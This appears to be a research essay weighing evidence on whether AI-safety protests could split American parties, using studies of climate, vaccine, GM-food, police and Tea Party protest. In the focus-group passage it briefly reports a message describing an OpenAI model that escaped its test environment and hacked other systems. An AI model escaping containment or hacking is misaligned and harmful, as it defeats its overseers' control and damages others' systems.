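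By 2025 the parties were also divided over the hepatitis B vaccine, which had previously drawn little controversy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,637 adults that November and found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans would be likely to recommend it for a newborn in their household. Days later, a government advisory panel whose members Kennedy had appointed voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending it for newborns whose mothers do not carry the virus, according to KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025). The share of newborns receiving the vaccine had already fallen from 83.5% in 2023 to 73.2% in 2025, according to AONL's *Hepatitis B vaccines for infants fall 10% over two years*.

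This weakens the idea that a low profile protects an issue. Most people had no reason to think about the hepatitis B vaccine for 30 years, but a fight over a different vaccine seems to have divided them over it. Gollust and colleagues had found no such spillover, but they tested the effect of one news report, not several years of conflict. An argument about data centres or Trump could divide people over AI risk in the same way, with or without marches.

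People who defended vaccines may have helped make vaccination a party issue. In 2013 Kahan criticised commentators for grouping doubts about vaccines with doubts about climate change and evolution. Few Americans opposed vaccines at the time, and he feared that this grouping would make vaccination another sign of party loyalty. In an experiment by his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, people who read a message that made this comparison showed signs of dividing over vaccines along the same lines as over climate change. AI campaigners who describe their opponents as the sort of people who deny climate change would run the same risk.

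In August 2026 Trump signed an order to cut the number of vaccines on the federal childhood schedule from 17 to 11. The Straits Times' *Trust in measles vaccines falls in US, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026) reported that 76% of Americans thought the MMR vaccine was safe in September, down from 84% in 2020, with the largest fall among Republicans. Reuters/Ipsos had still found 84% in February, which would fit an effect of the order, but KFF's polls showed no drop, with 81% confident in the vaccine's safety in January and May and 82% in October.

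Democrats have made defending vaccines a party cause. A week after Trump's order, two Democratic-aligned groups polled 525 voters in eight competitive congressional districts. Colorado Politics' *Democratic-aligned poll shows big majority of swing-seat voters support routine childhood vaccines* (2026) reported that the president of one group, 314 Action, called vaccine policy the Republicans' "greatest liability in the midterms".

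Vaccines have only partly become a party issue, because Republicans are not united against them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports a poll for Republican senators about Florida's plan to end all vaccine mandates. Half of Republican respondents supported the plan, compared with 17% of Democrats, but 60% of Republicans also agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh any risks.

### Genetically modified food did not divide the parties

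Genetically modified food comes from crops or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly. It has had visible opponents in the United States for decades. California voters narrowly rejected compulsory labels for it in 2012. In May 2013 a campaign called March Against Monsanto, named after a seed company, held protests in hundreds of cities around the world. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014.

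The public was uneasy as well. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of adults said genetically modified food was unsafe to eat, while 88% of the scientists Pew questioned said it was safe. This gap between public and expert opinion was about as wide as any on a scientific subject, which might have made the issue attractive to a politician looking for a divisive issue. Yet in a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said such food was worse for people's health than other food.

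Judging by Pew's question, Republicans did not become the defenders of genetically modified food, although they had as much reason to see its opponents as left-wing as they have to see AI campaigners that way. The activists' main target was a large corporation, and many of them came from the environmental movement. Visible activists are therefore not always enough to make a cause partisan, which counts against premise 4, at least as a general rule.

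One reason may be that politicians did not take sides on genetically modified food by party. In 2016 a Republican senator from Kansas and a Democratic senator from Michigan negotiated a national labelling law, which Barack Obama signed. The law overrode Vermont's stricter rules, and Bernie Sanders, the state's senator, fought it, so some of the strongest disagreement was among politicians on the left. Both parties also have members from farming states, where many growers plant genetically modified crops.

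Genetically modified food is still a less reassuring case than it looks. It never came close to deciding a presidential election, so it does not show what happens when an issue becomes central to national politics. The activists mostly asked for labels, which cost companies far less than a pause would cost AI developers. A survey from 2016 also does not show what the parties think now. Kennedy has since brought many critics of the food industry into a Republican administration, which could have opened a gap in the opposite direction from the one a critic of protest would predict.

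### The trouble with choosing famous precedents

Someone who warns that AI will divide the parties, as climate change and vaccines did, has picked two cases with that outcome. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. It can make a harmless feature look dangerous because it leaves out issues that shared the feature but did not divide the parties.

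| | Divided the parties | Did not divide them | Share that divided them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became prominent | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Stayed obscure | 15 | 45 | 25% |

In this example, a quarter of the issues divided the parties whether or not they were prominent, so prominence made no difference. But hardly anyone remembers the 15 divisive issues that stayed obscure, or thinks of the 30 prominent issues that did not divide the parties as examples. A writer looking for precedents will recall the 10 issues that were both prominent and divisive, and conclude that prominence divides parties.

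The same objection applies to choosing genetically modified food because it did not divide the parties. Comparing cases with different outcomes is better than collecting cases with the same outcome, because a feature present in both cases cannot by itself explain the difference. But a few contrasting cases cannot show how often prominent issues divide the parties. That would take a list of issues drawn up by someone who did not yet know how they turned out. The list would need to include public campaigns such as the one against drunk driving, which few people would think to mention in an argument about polarization.

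### What the divided cases had in common

The table compares the cases, with climate change shown at two dates. All the entries except the party gaps are judgements, and another reader might change a few of them.

| Case | Prominence | Visible activists | Leaders split by party | Remedy touches an existing party quarrel | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1990s | Low | Few | No | Little | No sign of one |
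| HPV vaccine, 2006–07 | High | Yes, on both sides | Partly | Yes, over sex education and parents' rights | Cultural division, party gap unclear |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Moderate | Yes | No | Partly, over regulation of business | 1 point |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2021 | Very high | Yes | Mostly | Yes, over the government's powers | 32 points |
| MMR school requirement, 2019 | Moderate | Yes, against vaccines | Mostly not | A little | 7 points |
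| MMR school requirement, 2025 | High | Yes, against vaccines | Yes | Yes, over mandates | 34 points |
| Climate change, 1990 | High | Some, but no mass marches | Not clearly | Partly | Almost none |
| Climate change, 2008 | High | Some, but no mass marches | Yes, in Congress | Yes, over taxes and regulation | 35 points |

The gap between the parties most closely matches whether their leaders had split. It was above 30 points in all three rows where leaders had mostly divided, and below 10 in every other row with a poll. Visible activism is a poor predictor of the gap, because there were visible activists on genetically modified food and on the MMR vaccine in 2019, when the parties still largely agreed. Prominence is only a slightly better predictor, since climate change was in the news in 1990 but did not divide people by party.

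The remedy also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of leaders, because politicians are more likely to divide over a remedy that involves an old dispute. The MMR cases suggest that the remedy alone is not enough to divide the parties. Schools required the same vaccine in 2019 and 2025, but the pandemic made mandates a party issue between those years.

All this rests on very few cases. The eight rows cover perhaps five separate histories, because the COVID-19 vaccines and the later MMR figures belong to one story and climate change appears twice. The HPV vaccine also has no clear party gap to compare. Leaders may have followed their voters, as the boos in Alabama suggest. If so, a split between leaders would be partly a result of the party gap rather than its cause.

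AI in 2026 is more like the cases that divided the parties than like genetically modified food. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and campaigners want business regulation and a treaty, both kinds of policy the parties have long disagreed about. But AI differs from climate change in 2008 in that large majorities of Republican voters put safety ahead of innovation.

People protested against Monsanto over genetically modified food, and for the environment on the first Earth Day, before either issue had a wide party gap. The parties did not divide soon afterwards on either issue. But Earth Day came before the parties had sorted by ideology, and no president argued against the Monsanto protesters.

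## What protest does to opinion among each party's supporters

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of protest in the histories of climate change and vaccines, because politicians, companies and news events were influencing opinion at the same time. They can isolate it in experiments, and can nearly do so using chance events such as rain on the day of a rally. In studies that report results by party or ideology, peaceful protest mostly increased support among people who already leaned towards the cause. That widens the party gap even if nobody on the other side turns against the cause.

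### Three results with the same average

Studies of protest often report a single average effect, which can hide how opinion changed within each party. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and that 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favour a pause in AI development. After a march, overall support rises from 55% to 59%. The table uses invented figures to show three ways this could happen.

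| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Average | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the march | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| Both parties move the same way | 64% | 54% | 59% | 10 points |
| Only the more sympathetic party moves | 68% | 50% | 59% | 18 points |
| The parties move apart | 72% | 46% | 59% | 26 points |

The average rises by half the sum of the two parties' changes, while the gap grows by the difference between them, so we cannot infer the change in the gap from the change in the average. A campaigner who saw only the average would judge the three marches equally successful, although the last one more than doubled the party gap.

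The gap widens in both of the last two rows, but Republicans turn against a pause only in the last. A campaigner who needs Republican senators would care a great deal about that difference, which the size of the gap alone doesn't show.

### Peaceful protest mostly moves sympathisers

Bugden's *Does Climate Protest Work?* (2020) describes a survey experiment in which 1,421 people either read about a type of climate protest or were in a control condition. Reading about a peaceful march increased support for the climate movement among Democrats and independents, and reading about civil disobedience, in which protesters deliberately break the law, increased it among Democrats. Neither had a detectable effect on Republicans, and no group turned against the movement. This matches the third row of the table, where only the more sympathetic party moves.

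The experiment found no Republican backlash, but it would probably have missed one of 5 points. If a third of the participants were Republicans, split equally among the march, civil disobedience and control groups, each group had about 160 Republicans. On a yes-or-no question, two groups of that size have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

In May 2020 police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. The main study of these protests, Reny and Newman's *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (2021), has a large enough sample. It used a survey that questioned about 900 Americans a day, with 378,507 respondents between July 2019 and September 2020. Reny and Newman estimated the protests' effect on opinion in three steps.

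1. They chose 28 May as the cutoff, because the protests had spread nationwide the day before.
2. They fitted one line to the daily results before the cutoff and another to the results after it.
3. They took the jump between the two lines at the cutoff as the effect. Slower influences on opinion, such as the election campaign, should not produce a sudden jump.

After the George Floyd protests began, unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, and the perception that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. The public moved towards the protesters on average, but Reny and Newman found that almost all the movement was among strong Democrats and people with little racial prejudice. Conservatives' views changed slightly and briefly, or not at all. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about the police before Floyd's death,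 and the protests divided them further.

The change seems to have come through the news. It appeared only among people interested in politics who followed news or social media. It was larger and lasted longer among people who watched the liberal channel MSNBC but not the conservative Fox News than among those who did the reverse. Protests in a person's own county made almost no difference. Zaller's model predicts something similar when attentive people on each side hear different messages.

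Reny and Newman cannot fully separate the effect of the protests from the effects of Floyd's killing, the video of it or politicians' reactions, because all of these came within days of each other. They also looked at 15 other police killings of unarmed Black people during the survey period, none of which led to nationwide protests or much national news coverage. Opinion of the police barely changed after them. This suggests that protest mattered, although the video of Floyd's death may also have made it more shocking than the others.

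The shift among strong Democrats shrank considerably over the following weeks, but several months later they still viewed the police less favourably than before Floyd's death. A poll taken in the week after a march could therefore exaggerate any lasting change in the party gap.

### What rainy days show about votes

On 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies across the country. The right-wing movement opposed the Democratic government's policies and mostly supported Republican candidates.

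*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the rallies with places where it did not. Rain cut attendance by about half. Comparing places by rally size would be misleading, because conservative places probably both hold larger rallies and elect more Republicans. Rainy and dry counties had voted much alike in earlier elections, and the researchers also adjusted for how likely rain was in each place, so later differences between the two groups were probably due to the rallies.

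Dry weather on the day of a Tea Party rally still affected local opinion a year and a half later. In October 2010, people in districts that had been dry that day were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, when the average was 12%. They were also about 6 points more likely to oppose raising taxes on incomes above $250,000, and about 5 points more likely to view President Obama unfavourably. These figures combine supporters of all parties, so the rallies may have persuaded independents and some Democrats, or may only have made Republicans more conservative.

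The election results are more informative about the two sides. In the House elections that November, the Republican vote in dry counties was higher by about 1% of the population. Madestam and colleagues found little evidence of an effect on the number of Democratic votes. Again, only the sympathetic side seems to have moved, but the estimate for Democratic votes is imprecise. The data are also consistent with a Democratic increase of up to 0.8% of the population, nearly as large as the Republican gain.

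Comparisons based on rain also can't detect a backlash among Democrats that was equally strong in rainy and dry counties. A Democrat who saw the rallies on national television could have disliked them whatever the weather in her county. Critics of AI protest worry about this kind of reaction among Republicans.

The Tea Party effects probably lasted because the rallies left organisations behind. Counties that were dry for the 2009 rallies had about 13% more local organisers in 2010, and the lack of rain roughly doubled attendance at the 2010 rallies. Local newspapers in dry areas gave the movement more coverage only on the day of the rallies and around a few later events. Madestam and colleagues think that personal contact within small local groups was crucial. An AI march that people read about once and forget is unlikely to have effects that last as long, whether good or bad.

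*Weather to protest* uses rain in a similar way to study how the Floyd protests affected the 2020 presidential election. Protest increased the Democratic share of the vote in affected counties, and not only by raising turnout among existing Democratic voters. Conservatives reacted against the protests at first, but voting later shifted towards the Democrats, so the early reaction was a poor guide to the protests' effect on the election.

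This result is hard to reconcile with Reny and Newman's finding that local protest made almost no difference to views of the police. But the two studies measured different things, and people can change how they vote without changing their opinion of the police. Local effects may also have appeared only after the survey ended.

If protest makes people change parties, it can widen the party gap without changing anyone's opinion on the issue. Suppose 80 of 100 Democrats and 40 of 100 Republicans support a cause, and protest leads five of those 40 Republicans to become Democrats. Now 85 of 105 Democrats (81%) and 35 of 95 Republicans (37%) support it. The gap has grown from 40 points to 44, though the same people support the cause. Reny and Newman found no meaningful effect of the Floyd protests on party identification, so party switching probably explains little of the wider gap in their data.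 It could matter more over several years of campaigning.

### Disruption and violence can cost support on both sides

Disruptive tactics may do harm without widening the party gap. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments with 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. For causes on the left and the right, including animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion, the experiments compared milder protest with actions that observers see as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

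Participants were less supportive of movements that used the more extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause itself. Support fell largely regardless of people's ideology or previous views on the issue. Feinberg, in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*, adds that extreme tactics reduce support even among people who would naturally sympathise. The researchers attribute this to observers seeing the actions as immoral, feeling less emotional connection to the movement and so identifying with it less.

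A movement could lose public support without becoming a party cause. In the earlier example, a loss of 6 points in both parties would take support for a pause from 60% to 54% among Democrats and from 50% to 44% among Republicans. The party gap would still be 10 points, but fewer than half of Republicans would now favour a pause.

These results seem to conflict with Bugden's, in which civil disobedience made Democrats more supportive of the climate movement. One possible reason is that Bugden compared civil disobedience with a control condition, while Feinberg and his colleagues compared extreme protest with milder protest. A sit-in might win more support than no protest and still win less than a march. Civil disobedience can also be much less disruptive than blocking a highway.

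Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), discussed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, examined more serious disruption. It studied how protests led by Black Americans affected voting in the 1960s and early 1970s. Wasow compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that did not.

In counties that were about 90% white, nearby peaceful protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby protest in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow also used rain to study the unrest after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. He estimated that violent protests that week lowered the Democratic share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearby, mostly white counties. Rain earlier or later that month, when there was little unrest, had no clear relationship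 with the vote, which makes it more likely that the protests caused the drop.

Wasow studied how counties voted, not what Republicans and Democrats thought about civil rights, so his results cannot show how protest changed the gap between the parties. They do show that some white voters responded to protest, and that whether they moved toward or away from the protesters' side depended on what the protesters did. This is more hopeful for peaceful campaigners than the Floyd study, in which conservatives hardly changed their views.

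The civil rights movement gained support while becoming more closely tied to one party, which complicates the idea that a cause has to choose between gaining support and staying out of party politics. In the early 1960s, both parties had supporters and opponents of civil rights, though historians find that the Democrats were becoming the party of civil rights as early as the 1940s. Peaceful protest then won the Democrats votes.

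It is uncertain how well evidence from the 1960s applies today. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, points out that racial attitudes and politics have changed a great deal, and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. Protest about AI differs even more, because the campaigners are not a minority group demanding equal treatment from the majority.

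### How far the results apply to AI

None of these studies concerned AI, and most of the causes had already divided people by party or ideology when the protests took place.

| Protest | Already a party issue? | More sympathetic side | Other side | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate march (Bugden) | Yes | More support | No detectable change | Immediate reaction only |
| Floyd protests (Reny and Newman) | Yes | Moved towards the protesters | Little or no change | Much smaller within weeks, but some left after months |
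| Tea Party rallies (Madestam and colleagues) | Yes | More Republican votes | No clear change in Democratic votes | At least 18 months |
| Extreme tactics (*The activist's dilemma*) | Mostly | Less support | Less support | Immediate reaction only |
| Civil rights protest (Wasow) | Partly | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Up to the next presidential election |

In the first three rows, only one side's opinion clearly changed. If protest about AI worked the same way, Democrats would become more supportive and Republican support would stay about the same, which would widen the party gap. *Weather to protest* found a conservative backlash, the closest result to the parties moving in opposite directions, but it did not last.

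But the risk of losing Republicans over AI may be greater than the earlier cases suggest. Few Republicans blamed human activity for climate change by the time of the climate strikes, so the movement could not have lost many of them, even in a strong backlash. Most Republicans still put AI safety ahead of innovation, so AI campaigners have far more Republican support to lose.

Bugden found that protest affected only people who were most certain that humans were causing climate change. Few Republicans were, which may be why Republicans as a group did not respond. Far more Republicans believe that AI is dangerous. If people respond to a march because they already believe in the danger, rather than because of their party, many Republicans could respond to a march about AI. Bugden's experiment cannot show whether belief or party made the difference, because the two were so closely connected.

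Messages about AI can move the left and the right in the same direction, as Battiston and colleagues found with their pessimistic statement about its economic effects. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reached a similar conclusion from focus groups on AI risk messages in July and August 2026. One message worked with all four groups, which were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes.

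These results are only a partial guide to how people would react to a protest. Focus groups are small, and the participants judged the message without seeing one. A conservative might respond differently to the same message from a marcher. But if Republicans agree with the message and still object to the protest, the problem is the protesters or their tactics, and campaigners can change both.

The target of a protest also matters. The Floyd protests were directed at the police, whom Republicans and Democrats already saw differently. In 2024, the two parties had roughly the same opinion of AI companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). By May 2026, Democrats' opinion had become much worse and Republicans' had improved. A march to a company's headquarters is therefore more likely to divide people by party now than it was two years ago. A march asking governments for a treaty has a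 different problem, which is that most Republicans prefer that the United States act alone.

A protest's size limits how much it can raise or lower support. Reny and Newman argued that if protests as large and as widely covered as those over Floyd's death did not move conservatives, smaller protests against police violence probably would not either. The AI marches have been far smaller. If a tenth of Republicans heard about a march and their support for a pause fell by 5 points as a result, support among all Republicans would fall by half a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Repeated marches or a much larger movement could have a larger effect in either direction.

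An experiment could measure the effect on people who do hear about a march, but it would have to be large. To measure a change in the party gap, researchers need four groups: Democrats and Republicans who read about a march, and Democrats and Republicans who do not. The uncertainty in all four adds up, so to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap on a yes-or-no question, they would need about 3,100 people in each group, or about 12,500 in total. That is nearly nine times as many as Bugden had. A smaller experiment that found no change in the gap would rule out only a large change.

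## Whether visible activists mark a cause as belonging to one side

Premise 4, that visible activists mark a cause as belonging to one party, does not always hold. After years of protest against genetically modified food, Republicans and Democrats still had almost the same opinion of it. But AI campaigners could put off one party's supporters in three ways.

1. People may dislike the type of person they imagine an activist to be.
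2. People may connect the cause with other causes that one side already owns.
3. The movement and a party may come to rely on the same people.

### The type of person people imagine

For *The ironic impact of activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir of the University of Toronto and her colleagues first asked Canadian students and Americans recruited online to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. Common answers were militant, eccentric and unhygienic (University of Toronto, *Haters*, 2013). "Tree-hugger" and "hippie" were among the most frequent answers for environmentalists (Sightline, 2013).

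The researchers then tested whether this stereotype changes how people respond to an argument. In one experiment, 89 students read a profile of a feminist and then an article about women's rights that she had supposedly written. Some profiles described a typical feminist who went to rallies, while others described one who preferred gentler methods, such as fundraising social events. The students then rated 22 statements about their own plans, such as getting involved in a women's rights initiative. Jarrett (2014) reports in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* that students who thought the rally-goer had written the article planned to do less, and that this was linked to the unflattering traits they saw in her. An experiment on an environmentalist, with 140 Americans, had a similar result, and those participants also did not want to be associated with him.

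Going to rallies was part of what made the activist "typical", so a march for an AI pause might bring the stereotype to mind regardless of who was marching. But the experiments were small. If the researchers split the 89 students equally between three profiles, each group had about 30 people, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations. The students were also reporting what they planned to do, and someone can favour a pause without wanting to join the people demanding one.

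The experiments do not show that the stereotype divides the parties, since a dislike shared by both parties would not change the gap between them. Republicans probably dislike hippies more than Democrats do, but Bashir and her colleagues did not test that. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology also point out that stereotypes of activists vary and that some are favourable.

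### What Greta Thunberg did for liberals and conservatives

*The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues, 2021) compares liberals' and conservatives' responses to a real activist, the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. It uses a survey of 1,303 American adults from November 2019, when she was already famous and Trump had publicly mocked her. People rated how familiar they were with her on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated how likely they would be to take each of 13 actions on global warming, such as attending a rally, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

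The researchers suspected that Thunberg might make people more willing to act partly by convincing them that they could achieve something together (collective efficacy). They therefore split the link between familiarity with her and willingness to act into the part explained by this belief and the rest. The table shows the difference in willingness, on a five-point scale, for each extra point of familiarity. "Liberals" and "conservatives" here are people one standard deviation to the left or right of the average.

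| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Through collective efficacy | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Not through collective efficacy | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.03 |

A liberal extremely familiar with Thunberg would score about one point higher on willingness to act than a liberal not familiar with her at all (4 × 0.25). For conservatives, the difference would be about a tenth of a point, so those who knew about her were no less willing to act, despite the attacks on her from the right. But liberals and conservatives were further apart among people very familiar with her, the same pattern as in Bugden's experiment on climate marches.

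The survey cannot show that Thunberg caused any of this, because people who already wanted to act had more reason to follow her. The link remained after the researchers allowed for support for climate activists in general, but they conceded in The Conversation that they could not be sure she was the cause.

### Ties to other causes

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from an experiment that did not involve protesters. In early 2016 Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, was spreading in Latin America. Americans' views of it did not depend on their politics, but some opponents of immigration had begun to blame migrants for spreading it, and some climate campaigners had begun to blame global warming.

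In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (2017), Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues tested how such links affect opinion. They gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories containing the same health information. The first was only about public health. The second opened with a warning from an invented group, Save our Planet, that global warming could spread Zika. The third opened with a warning from another invented group, Protect America's Borders, that illegal immigrants could spread it.

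The researchers then asked participants how dangerous Zika was and how worried they were that it would reach their area. They combined the two answers into a single score, measured in standard deviations from the average, and compared two groups with opposite values. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and collective action, and tend to worry about climate change. Hierarchical individualists accept differences of rank, want less government interference, and tend to worry about immigration.

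| Story | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health only | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Linked to global warming | 0.25 | −0.49 | 0.75 |
| Linked to immigration | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21, reversed |

(The 0.75 is the researchers' figure and differs slightly from the rounded scores.)

Linking Zika to global warming made hierarchical individualists less worried and did not make egalitarian communitarians any more worried. Linking it to immigration changed how worried both groups were and reversed which group was more worried. That reversal is much too large to be due to chance. The widening of the gap between the groups from 0.45 to 0.75 is less certain, because the change of 0.30 is only just larger than its margin of error.

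Even people one standard deviation above average in science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe, wrongly, that Europe had a Zika outbreak if the story made fear of Zika fit their group's values.

Two results weaken the case for applying this experiment to party gaps. The stories did not change support for policies against Zika, such as developing a vaccine. Kahan and colleagues suggest that support was already so high that it had little room to change, and that repeated exposure might have had an effect. More seriously, the pattern disappeared when the researchers sorted people by left–right outlook instead of cultural values. The experiment also changed both the subject linked to Zika and the group making the link, so it cannot show which mattered.

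Still, the October walkout resembled the global warming case, because its list of partners tied AI to climate change and immigration enforcement. Kahan and colleagues would expect such links to divide people less when their feelings about a risk are already settled. Pollsters have found concern about AI for years, but nobody knows whether it is settled enough to limit that division.

### Movements that share their people with a party

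The protests against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan show how a movement can come to depend on a party. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas drew on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at antiwar protests between 2007 and 2009. Many of the marchers were Democrats, who had come partly out of hostility to the Republicans. After Barack Obama won the presidency, Democrats withdrew and the movement shrank, even though both wars continued and Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan.

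A protest movement can easily become dependent on one party's supporters. Supporters of the party out of power are angry and willing to march. Organisers who want a large crowd invite speakers these people like, and supporters of the other party then have less reason to come. In time, the size of the movement depends on which party won the last election.

The case is weak evidence that marchers turn a cause into a party issue. Heaney and Rojas surveyed the people at the protests, not the public watching them. A Republican president had also started both wars, so most opponents would probably have been Democrats even if nobody had marched. Their work does show that a movement may lose its own side when that side wins, a risk that critics of AI protest rarely mention.

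AI campaigners risk marking their cause as Democratic because a Republican president opposes slowing AI down. Democrats who dislike him have an extra reason to join a march, but they would lose that reason if a Democrat won in 2028 and also refused to slow AI down.

There appears to be no published survey of how AI marchers vote. One would be cheap, and interviewing 100 of the roughly 150 people who gathered in San Francisco on 14 November would have shown the crowd's party split to within about 6 points. Without such figures, descriptions of AI protesters as left-wing are based on their partner organisations, slogans and appearance.

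### Who campaigns about AI and who signs

The campaigners who worry most about extinction do not look much like a Democratic crowd. At the San Francisco march in March 2026, Transformer counted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Some signs would have puzzled a passer-by, such as one wishing for computer chips to shatter. The speakers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's American branch.

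Other campaigners have closer ties to the left. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices in February. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, wants AI safety campaigners to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres.

Petitions have attracted a wider range of people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and several leading AI researchers.

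That list was clearly not a Democratic one. But signing a statement takes a minute and the news coverage lasts a day or two, and reporters did not notice many of Bannon's audience joining the marches after he signed. Democrats still became the more worried party in Pew's survey the following June, although the gap might have been wider without the list.

People who have an opinion of the AI safety movement disagree about where it belongs politically. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, while people on the left in Washington think they are "the devil". Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says that people elsewhere usually respond by asking who effective altruists are. So the movement may not have much of an activist identity yet,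 and opponents could still give it one.

### How the coverage pictured them

Some coverage of the March protest used an AI-generated picture of a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman, who was shouting into a megaphone in front of a banner about saving jobs. Transformer pointed out how little the picture resembled the real march. The marchers were a small group of earnest men, but the picture showed the stereotype that Bashir's participants described. Campaigners can't control such pictures, however carefully they dress and speak. It is not clear how many people saw this one.

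In September, Legal Insurrection presented the San Francisco protest as a project of the left. Eastman wrote that a "small but vocal contingent" had marched, and compared the marchers' warnings to earlier episodes of mass hysteria that she blamed on "leftists and their media minions". She took the matching T-shirts and disciplined message as signs that the movement was not grassroots. The conservative site HotAir republished the opening of her article five days later.

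Eastman's reference to mass hysteria linked to an article about Trump calling AI panic the next climate change hoax. This matters for premise 4 because the president had already tied AI risk to climate change, regardless of who marched. Some of her readers would have first heard the connection from him, and the protest then illustrated it.

The New York Post, a conservative newspaper, was less hostile in the passage that Eastman quoted. It called the marchers "AI critics", stressed how few they were, and described recent incidents with AI agents as "creepy". A Republican who read only that passage would not have learned that the protest was left-wing.

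In April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. The violence may make campaigners seem militant, but supporters of both parties are likely to hold that against them.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than premise 4. Links to one side's other causes can drive away people on the other side, but visible activists alone do not make a cause partisan. It is unknown whether this has happened to AI risk. One question in a national survey would be enough to find out, but no pollster seems to have asked Americans which party they think AI protesters support.

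### Keeping to a single cause

Some people in AI safety want campaigners to talk only about AI. They accept that the cause is political, since it needs regulation and treaties, but they object to campaigners giving opinions that the cause doesn't need, on subjects such as housing or the Middle East. Each of these opinions puts off people who would otherwise agree about AI. It may also make them doubt that the campaigners believe their own warnings, because someone who expected human extinction would be unlikely to spend time arguing about zoning.

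The Zika experiment partly supports this advice. It tested links made in the news story itself, which readers could not miss, whereas most people will never see an organiser's posts about housing. Thunberg has also campaigned over Gaza in recent years, so researchers could test whether conservatives now respond to her differently. The 2019 survey covers only the earlier period.

McCoy objects that a campaign with a single cause will stay small. He doubts that talk of extinction among wealthy technology workers in San Francisco will bring hundreds of people to a protest. The industry has more money than the campaigners, and he thinks they can make up for that only by allying with people who have other complaints. In a Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

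Anton Leicht fears the opposite problem, that a movement trying to address everybody's concerns may end up dropping AI risk, because the demands that draw a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, do not necessarily make good policy.

Keeping to one subject also gives a group only limited protection against its cause being linked to one side. PauseAI can talk only about AI, but it cannot stop another organisation from holding a walkout with climate groups on the same day, and it could not have stopped Trump from comparing AI risk to climate change.

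### Messengers from both parties

If people judge a cause by who speaks for it, campaigners could recruit speakers whom Republicans trust. The best support for this is Kahan's earlier experiment on the HPV vaccine, in which people stopped dividing along cultural lines when the experts for and against the vaccine swapped sides. A practical example comes from Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But ControlAI approached them directly, and Britain's parties are less divided over AI than America's.

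In a comment on Transformer's article about the movement, a reader argued for appealing to Trump's supporters, because a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The reader said conservatives have their own reasons to fear advanced AI, such as the prospect of living permanently on government payments with no way to improve their lives through work. As a precedent, the reader cited Republican senator Mike Lee's attempt to sell off public land, saying that opposition from Trump's own supporters was crucial.

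That precedent is encouraging but not very close. Trump's supporters were opposing a senator to defend land that many of them use, whereas on AI they would be opposing the president.

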